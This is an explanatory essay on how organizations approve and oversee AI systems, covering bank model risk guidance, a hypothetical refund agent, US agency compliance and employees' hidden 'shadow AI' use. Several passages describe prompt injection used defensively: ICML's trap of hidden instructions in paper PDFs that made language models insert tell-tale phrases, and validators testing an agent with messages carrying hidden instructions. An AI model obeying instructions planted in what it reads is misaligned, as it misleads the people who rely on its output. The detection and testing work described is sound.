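A deployer can report its AI's error rate only if somebody has measured it, and many organizations deploy AI systems without asking for one. Large banks have long experience of asking for error rates before they put a model into use. From 2011, US regulators expected them to practice model risk management, in which a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on.

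### How a bank approves a model

The practice took its present form in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Most of the models it covered were statistical, such as those that estimated how likely a borrower was to default.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 but describes much the same steps. A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. It ranks them by materiality, based on how much business depends on a model's output and the output's purpose. A model that prices a whole mortgage portfolio gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts calls to a branch.

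Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Validators examine the model's design and data, look for its limits, and compare its outputs with what happened. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it should restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Monitoring continues after validation, because a model that worked on last year's customers may fail on this year's.

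The same discipline applies to models that a bank buys, even when the vendor won't reveal the code or the data, but it is difficult to apply. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of financial firms had somebody accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a flaw in a model, are independent enough to report it, and have enough influence in the bank to get it fixed. Meta's risk assessors had similar influence until product teams began making the decision themselves.

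### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

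The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that can move customers' money. Banks must work out suitable controls for such an agent on their own, which leaves them with many unresolved concerns about AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

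American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the old guidance as a defense against bad models and says the new guidance also treats not using models as a risk. It warns banks not to read the exclusion of generative AI as permission to leave it ungoverned.

In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies promised to ask "in the near future" for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have done so by early December. Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk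 tiers for examiners to use.

On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term it uses, following an executive order, for what is usually called AI. The framework deals mainly with the generative systems and agents that the April guidance left out. But it creates no requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, and most of its advice describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

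Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has gone further with its model risk principles, which were published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. They count systems with qualitative output, such as text, as models, whereas the US definition covers only systems that produce "quantitative estimates".

| | US guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 | UK principles, in effect since May 2024 |
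|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners | Banks that use their own models to calculate required capital |
| Generative AI and agents | Out of scope | Main subject | No general exclusion |
| Force | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Sets no requirements | The regulator expects banks to comply and to make a senior manager accountable |

A bank in London therefore has a named executive whom the regulator can question about a failed approval process. In the United States, regulators are also becoming more selective about what they criticize. In August the OCC announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on when examiners may demand corrections, whose stated aim is to focus on the most significant risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such policies, which could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according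 to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### A refund agent goes through the process

Nothing in these steps is peculiar to banks. Suppose an online retailer gets 2,000 refund requests a day, averaging 40 euros each. An AI agent reads each request and drafts a decision, and one of ten clerks approves it. The head of customer service proposes letting the agent settle requests under 100 euros alone. (All the numbers are invented.)

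The retailer first records its existing agent in an inventory. The entry lists the agent's owner and vendor, the systems it can reach, the most it can pay, and the level of human review, which is currently a clerk approving every decision. If the entry left out the level of review, the proposal might not look like a change, because the software stays the same.

The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and how much it can do alone, not by how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the refund agent moves up a tier when it no longer needs a clerk's approval.

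Validators then test the agent. They should have specialists decide 1,000 requests without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets of decisions. This is a better test than counting how often clerks overruled the agent last year, because a low count means little if the clerks approved most drafts at a glance. The validators should also send the agent false claims and messages with hidden instructions, since some customers will. Finally, they should plant errors among the clerks' cases to find out what the retailer would lose by removing the clerks, since clerks who catch only 5% of errors provide very little protection.

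The challenger should come from outside customer service and gain nothing from the savings. They might ask what happens if the agent pays the same customer 50 times, or who would take over if the vendor withdrew the model. They might find that requests under 50 euros are safe to automate but larger ones attract fraud. The retailer could then approve a 50-euro limit with a daily cap on total payments, and keep enough clerks to restore full human approval within a day.

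After launch, clerks check a random sample of both payments and refusals. If errors pass an agreed threshold, they resume approvals until somebody finds the cause. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand helps, because a manager who has already announced the savings will be reluctant to conclude that the error rate is too high.

### Treating less review as a change

Banks routinely revalidate a model after its developers change it. Human review can shrink even when the model stays the same, so the retailer needs a broader rule that requires fresh approval for any cut in review. The OCC framework makes a related suggestion, that banks document, before deployment and after a material change, when a system needs human review.

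The broader rule would require approval for raising the limit from 50 to 100 euros or for cutting checks from 5% of refunds to 1%. It would also require approval for a vendor's new default setting if it removed a prompt, as Claude Code's did in August.

Staffing cuts are easier to miss. Ten clerks working seven hours each can spend about two minutes on each request. If the retailer cuts the team to four, they have about 50 seconds. The inventory would still show that a person approves every refund, but the clerks would probably catch fewer errors. The retailer should also record the expected time per case and treat a large drop as a change.

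Requiring approval for every small adjustment would be tedious, and managers would find ways around it. A retailer could let a manager change the sampling rate within a set range and require a new review only for changes beyond it. The retailer would also need to track the cumulative change, or a manager could lower the rate from 5% to 1% in eight small steps that nobody else examined.

### Why agents are harder to validate

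A conventional credit model gives the same score to the same application until somebody changes it, whereas an agent may handle two identical refund requests differently. The agent's vendor may also update the underlying model without consulting the retailer, after which the validation report no longer describes the system in use.

Rare failures are also hard to find in advance. Suppose the agent badly mishandles one request in 10,000. A test on 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. At 2,000 live requests a day, it would occur about once every five days. Ordinary software testing has the same limitation, but an agent with access to the payment system can turn one mistake into many before anybody checks the sample.

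The OCC acknowledges some of this. Its framework would adjust the scope and frequency of model risk work for systems whose answers vary or whose vendors update them continuously, and would have banks monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. For agents, then, limits on what the system can do and a tested way to stop it matter more than the initial validation. US agencies also proposed new guidance on vendor risk in September and extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

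### Whose losses does the process count?

Model risk management exists to protect the bank. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on faulty or misused models, and the 2026 guidance changes the phrase to "adverse financial consequences". Under either definition, a validator can do excellent work and still ignore harm to others.

Suppose that in 10,000 refund requests the retailer's agent wrongly pays 50 and wrongly refuses 150, each worth 40 euros. The retailer loses 2,000 euros on the wrong payments but keeps 6,000 euros that it owed to customers. Until those customers complain or leave, its accounts will look 4,000 euros better than if the agent had made no mistakes. Validators who measured only the retailer's losses might recommend expanding the agent's powers.

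The remedy is to count all the damage a wrongful refusal does to the customer, by setting b, the deployer's share of that damage, to one in the approval decision. Nobody can force a retailer to do this through an internal process. But the OCC framework includes customer impact among the factors a bank could consider, and consumer protection law gives banks a reason to take it seriously.

Workers fare worse under this process. The OCC says staff will benefit from automation because they will be free to "focus on higher value tasks". Reviewers assess whether the system works well enough, and if it does, six clerks can lose their jobs without anyone having raised an objection that counts in the review.

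Leaving staff out may also make the approval process worse at assessing proposals. Commonwealth Bank's own assessment of its voice bot went unchallenged until the staff's union disputed it, and the union's objection carried weight because it could go to a tribunal. A company could get such a challenge earlier by asking the people who do the work to comment on a proposal before anyone approves it.

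### Has it prevented failures?

There is little evidence on whether internal approval can restrain automation at banks, because no one can count the disasters that banks avoided by rejecting a model. Two prominent failures show that a bank can have an approval process and still make the wrong decision.

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much one of its trading portfolios could lose on a bad day, which roughly halved the estimate. The bank later lost about $6 billion on the portfolio in the "London Whale" affair. JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the model relied on manually updated spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. It also found that staff in the unit that wanted the model had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that the reviewers may have overlooked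 flaws as a result.

The unit that sponsored the request stood to gain from it, as the head of customer service does in the refund example. This is hard to avoid because the people who know a task best usually run it. Independent reviewers can help, but JPMorgan had them and they gave way. According to the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigor, not on how a bank organizes its risk staff. That is sensible for a small bank that can't afford a separate team, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to put reviewers under the manager whose proposals they review.

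Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review the following month found that when the bank's models showed it exceeding its limits on interest rate risk, managers had changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there. This lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk.

Neither case shows that model risk management is useless. The public learns about failures but not about successful rejections, so the record would look bad even if the process stopped nine flawed models for each one it let through. To measure how much the process restrains banks, researchers would need the share of proposals that challengers rejected or sent back with conditions, and the error rates of the models that went live. The US guidance doesn't ask banks to publish either figure.

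### Shopify puts the burden of proof on people

Few companies outside finance have an approval process as formal as a bank's, and it is often unclear who would run one. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 28% of respondents at organizations using AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance and 17% said the board was, but neither is likely to review an individual system such as an AI agent that handles refunds.

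A bank requires whoever wants to use a model to show that it works, but some companies require teams to justify hiring people rather than using AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that teams must show why they cannot get their work done using AI before asking for more staff or resources.

The difference matters most when nobody knows whether AI can do the job. Suppose managers consider 100 tasks, of which AI can clearly do 30, clearly can't do another 30, and may or may not be able to do the other 40. The company automates 30 tasks if the uncertain ones stay with people unless somebody proves that AI can do them, but 70 if they go to AI unless somebody proves that it can't.

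Shopify's rule covers requests for additional resources and does not require anyone to dismiss existing staff. It may lead to useful experiments, since a manager has to try the AI before calling it inadequate. But nobody independent has to check the result, and a manager who needs help by next month may settle for an AI system that almost works. A company could use both rules, so that managers try AI before they hire and somebody else validates it before it acts alone. Both rules cover only the uses that managers bring forward, and employees can adopt tools without asking anyone.

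### The US government's rules for itself

The US government requires more of its own agencies than of banks. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An AI use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off on it.

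Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including how it compares with the existing way of doing the work. Someone must independently review the case before the agency accepts the risk. The agency must also monitor for harm, train the people who oversee the system, offer appeals, and stop any use that doesn't comply.

The memorandum allows exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Chief AI officers must also promote AI in their agencies, so the office that reviews AI uses also has a sponsor's interest in them.

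Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 of them and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others from use or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

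Other agencies reclassified some of their systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant often makes no decisions about anyone's rights. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had published no update, although Homeland Security was using a high-impact app that identifies people from photographs.

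So the deadline did stop or delay some automation, which is more than the published record shows for banks. It also gave agencies a reason to rank their systems lower, and a bank or retailer that ranks its own systems has the same incentive. The agencies have to publish their inventories, so reporters could compare versions and see which labels had changed. A bank's inventory is private, so only its examiners are likely to notice such changes.

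## Does the organization know what its employees have automated?

An organization's inventory of AI systems includes only those that someone reported. Employees who use a chatbot on their own phones to do part of their job usually don't report it, so the organization's records still show a person doing that work. Shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use for work without their organization's approval or knowledge, is the hardest case for the view that organizations decide what to automate.

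### Reviewers who handed over the reviewing

In 2026, the organizers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, caught some reviewers using language models against the conference's rules. ICML asks researchers to review one another's papers. That year, some reviewers were allowed to use a model to help them understand a paper or polish a review. Others had agreed not to use one, and the organizers did not put anyone who strongly preferred the looser rule in that group.

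The organizers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that this identified 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it in 795 reviews. The conference removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

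This is better evidence than a survey because it didn't rely on reviewers to admit to using AI. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the total includes reviews under the looser rule, so the rate among reviewers who had promised to use no AI was higher. The trap also could catch only reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

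The organizers had decided how much human judgment these papers would get, and 506 people individually changed that decision. The same could happen at an insurer where software drafts decisions on claims and ten handlers approve them. If six handlers paste each file into a chatbot and copy its answer, 60% of claims go through without human judgment, although no manager proposed that.

Claimants might not be worse off. In Anthropic's test, an automated check caught far more of the planted commands than people did, so the chatbot could be a better reviewer than a tired handler. But it could also repeat the drafting software's mistakes, and the insurer can't measure the chatbot's accuracy without knowing that it's being used.

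### Phones, built-in assistants and home-made agents

The simplest way for employees to use AI without their organization's knowledge is on a personal device. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. He said there would be "a lot of shrugged shoulders" without it.

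Other employees use assistants that were added to software their company had already approved. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works in Word and Outlook, and nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 use it, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). A company that bought Copilot may not know that a credit officer now uses it to write the reasons for refusing a loan.

Employees can also set up their own agents, which are harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that such an agent runs on the employee's laptop with the employee's permissions, so someone who is allowed to pay invoices can build an agent that pays them. An agent written as a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, so it doesn't appear in a list of installed software. Its network traffic looks like any other encrypted connection, and an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop may produce no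 outside traffic.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could speed up the growth of shadow IT, which is any technology that the IT department has not approved. An agent can write scripts and set up further unapproved tools, some of which are agents too. In their model, shadow IT grows exponentially once such agents multiply faster than the organization retires them. Suppose each agent leads to 0.2 new ones a month. If the company retires 10% a month, the number roughly triples in a year. If it retires 25%, the number falls by almost half. (These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis don't claim to have measured any.)

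### What employees admit

The largest survey of hidden use is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*) from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use in some way, for example by presenting AI output as their own. Some had broken their employer's rules on AI (44%) or put company information into a public tool (48%). More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, so they had decided for themselves both to hand over the task and to drop the review.

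These totals include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the share who had broken the rules falls from 44% to 31%. The answers are also about two years old, and more recent surveys give very different figures.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | 27% had used unapproved AI tools |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 US employees | 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
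| Lenovo, December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organizations in 12 countries | Up to a third used AI without the IT department's oversight |

The 1Password result comes from Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*, the Cybernews result from MarketingProfs, and the Lenovo result from HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Much of the spread in these results probably comes from the ambiguity of the word "unapproved". In the Melbourne study, 41% of employees said their organization had no policy on generative AI and 19% didn't know whether it had one. These employees could honestly describe their AI use as either approved or unapproved.

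Asking employers doesn't solve the problem, because staff can use AI without the firm knowing. For this reason, the German labor research institute IAB (2026) treats its own survey of firms as a lower bound on AI use. Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025) ("Employees increasingly use shadow AI") reports that in October 2025, 8% of German companies believed private AI tools were widespread among their staff, 17% knew of isolated cases, and another 17% weren't sure but assumed that staff were using them.

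### What the traffic shows

Security companies can observe employees' behavior directly. Netskope, which monitors its customers' traffic, published worldwide figures for 2025, and Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* gives the company's figures for Europe.

| Share of AI users | Worldwide, start | Worldwide, end | Europe, start | Europe, end |
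|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a personal account | 78% | 47% | 79% | 43% |
| Use an account the organization manages | 25% | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| Switch between the two | 4% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

After subtracting people who switch between accounts, the share using only personal accounts fell from 74% to 38% worldwide. But the number of people using AI tripled in the average organization over the same year, so hidden use can involve more people even as its share shrinks. Counting those who switch, an organization that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300 users, 141 of them on personal accounts.

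Verizon's 2026 data breach report gives a higher figure, with 67% of AI users on company devices using personal accounts. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes this figure to browser data from one vendor, Keep Aware, whose customers may differ from Netskope's.

The same report shows how such figures get distorted. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes it as finding that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, "authorized or not". But Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that use of "unapproved" AI had tripled to 45%, even though the data included approved use.

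Traffic data and surveys miss different things. Netskope's monitoring won't detect Walinski's phone if it never connects to the company's network, but he could mention it in a survey. Monitoring picks up employees who would lie in a survey or who don't realize they're using a personal account. Neither method reveals much about which tasks people have handed over to AI. Security companies also profit from alarm about shadow AI, though Netskope published the fall in personal accounts.

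### Why they keep it quiet

The obvious reason to use AI is to save time, and employees who wait for approval save none until they get it. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 60% of employees would accept security risks to work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option. According to Williams's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), BlackFog surveyed 2,000 people in Britain and the United States.

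*The Fabricated Front* (2026), an interview study, found that workers saw using AI as a way to work efficiently, not as hiding something, when the finished product stayed the same. If their employer asked for a report and got one, they felt no need to explain how they wrote it. They were more careful when a piece of writing had to sound like them.

Others are afraid to say they use AI. In a Slingshot survey described in BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet. The youngest worried about being judged (47%) or seeming to cut corners (44%), while older employees mostly saw no need to mention it.

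Employees also have a financial reason to stay silent. A claims handler who finishes the day's files by two o'clock and says so may get more files, or may show the insurer that it needs fewer handlers. Deel, which sells personnel software, cites an April 2026 survey of 1,000 US employees in which 74.3% of those at companies that had laid people off concealed their AI use. If that pattern holds, an employer that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI makes it harder to learn which of its work AI can already do.

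### Leaks and their price

The best-known incident is still Samsung's. Canale and Soulis recount that the company banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Source code remains the most common type of data in the violations Netskope detects, at 42%, followed by regulated data such as health records at 32%.

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports from the same study that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and that breaches involving it cost an average of $5.39 million, about 8% more than the overall average. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that more than one in five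 of the affected organizations paid a regulatory fine.

Shadow AI may not have caused the extra $400,000 in costs. The study relies on organizations' own reports, estimates costs without using their accounts, and doesn't adjust for other differences between them. A sprawling company with poor records, for example, might have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

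Breach costs don't include the cost of bad decisions. A handler's chatbot can wrongly reject a claim without leaking any data, and the insurer will probably record the mistake as the handler's own. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who used AI said it had led them to make mistakes at work.

### Which responses reduce hidden use?

In the Melbourne data, risky or forbidden uses of AI, such as uploading company information, were more common where employees reported a ban (67%) than where a policy guided AI use (56%) or where there was no policy (33%). The study suggests that bans may be ineffective.

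This comparison is weaker evidence against bans than it seems, because the survey asked these questions only of people who use AI, which leaves out everyone a ban has stopped. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI at a company with no policy, and a third of them, or 20 people, do something risky. If a ban cut the number of users to 20 and two-thirds of them did something risky, the number of people taking risks would fall to about 13. A ban also turns harmless uses into violations, and companies with more sensitive data or a recent leak are more likely to impose one.

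Some employees do comply, and 14% of those who never used AI at work gave lack of approval as a reason. But a ban can also lead others to hide their use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom rely on AI to keep up with colleagues. Five of the eight whose employers had banned it used it anyway, and three participants described using their own laptops.

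Blocking particular applications has a better record. The number of generative AI applications Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600 during 2025, but the average organization went from using six to only eight. Netskope attributes the small rise to blocking, though most of the new applications may simply have been unpopular.

The strongest evidence is for giving employees an approved tool, since personal accounts became less common as managed accounts spread. Companies were not randomly assigned to provide accounts, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The tool also has to meet employees' needs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools often don't, and the growing number of people who switch accounts suggests the same.

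Giving employees an approved chatbot account does more to stop the leak than to stop hidden automation, because a claims handler can approve claims unread with the company's chatbot as easily as with a private one. But the company can log requests to its own chatbot, and a manager who found 300 claims in the log with the question "approve or reject?" would know that the handler was letting the chatbot decide.

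The counterpart for agents is a register backed by software that looks for unlisted ones. Canale and Soulis built a detector that scans Windows computers every hour without reading the content of anyone's work. It shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. In a small test with 12 artificial agents, it found all 12 in most runs. A single scan caught an intermittently running agent about a third of the time. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent about 96% of the time. The detector missed very short-lived agents. Canale and Soulis did not test whether employees who see the notice stop using the agents.

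Few companies search at all. In IBM's study, 29% of organizations regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34% a year earlier.

A company could also offer an amnesty to employees who disclose what they have automated. No published study seems to have tested whether this works. Employees who fear redundancy would also want a promise that they will keep their jobs, which a company planning layoffs can't honestly make.

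### Is looking away a decision?

Defenders of the deployer view can answer that managers often know about shadow AI and like the results. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use, and 93% of executives and senior managers used such tools themselves. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that AI use rises with seniority, based on data on more than 30,000 US employees. In the 1Password survey, 73% of workers said their employer encouraged them to experiment.

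In some companies, automation by employees amounts to a company decision. If an insurer raises the daily target from 25 files to 60 and hires nobody, it has chosen automation, whatever its official policy. Tolerating a practice that managers can see is also a choice, and the company can reasonably be held responsible for it.

But managers who know that their staff use ChatGPT may assume it is only for tasks like tidying emails. They haven't decided how much human review to keep unless they know, for example, that a claims handler lets it settle claims. Open support may also be rarer than the Cybernews figure suggests. In May 2026, Gallup found that 36% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supported its use. So the organization often chooses the conditions that lead to shadow AI, such as targets, slow approvals and a lack of monitoring. Employees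 then choose which tasks to automate and how much to check the results, and nobody estimates the error rate or the damage.

### Duties that assume the deployer knows

A deployer of high-risk AI systems can meet its duties under the EU AI Act only if it knows which systems it uses. Suppose a recruiter at the German retailer pastes applications into a personal chatbot account and asks for a score out of ten. If the retailer doesn't know about this, it can't tell applicants that the system is being used, keep the system's logs or appoint someone to oversee it.

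It is unclear whether the retailer would count as the deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. A retailer that had banned the chatbot and enforced the ban could argue that the recruiter acted alone. That argument would be much weaker if the recruiter's manager knew and approved. The duties for recruitment systems start only in December 2027, which gives companies time to find out which AI systems their staff use. Emerging Europe warns that this is the slow part of preparing, and that an organization unable to list its AI systems in 2026 won't be able to document compliance in 2027.

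An organization's ignorance probably protects it less when a customer sues for compensation. Air Canada had to pay because its website misled a passenger. An employee who copied the same wrong answer from a private chatbot would have misled the passenger just as much, and the airline would have had more trouble reconstructing what happened because the chatbot conversation would be in an account it didn't control.

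Hidden use also undermines laws that depend on whether a person really made a decision. A manager who has a chatbot write two paragraphs of reasons for a dismissal leaves a more convincing record than one who reads the file and writes a three-word note. Colorado's ban on AI help in human reviews will also be hard to enforce, because an employer is unlikely to notice a reviewer quietly asking a chatbot unless it hides a phrase in the file to detect this, as ICML did.
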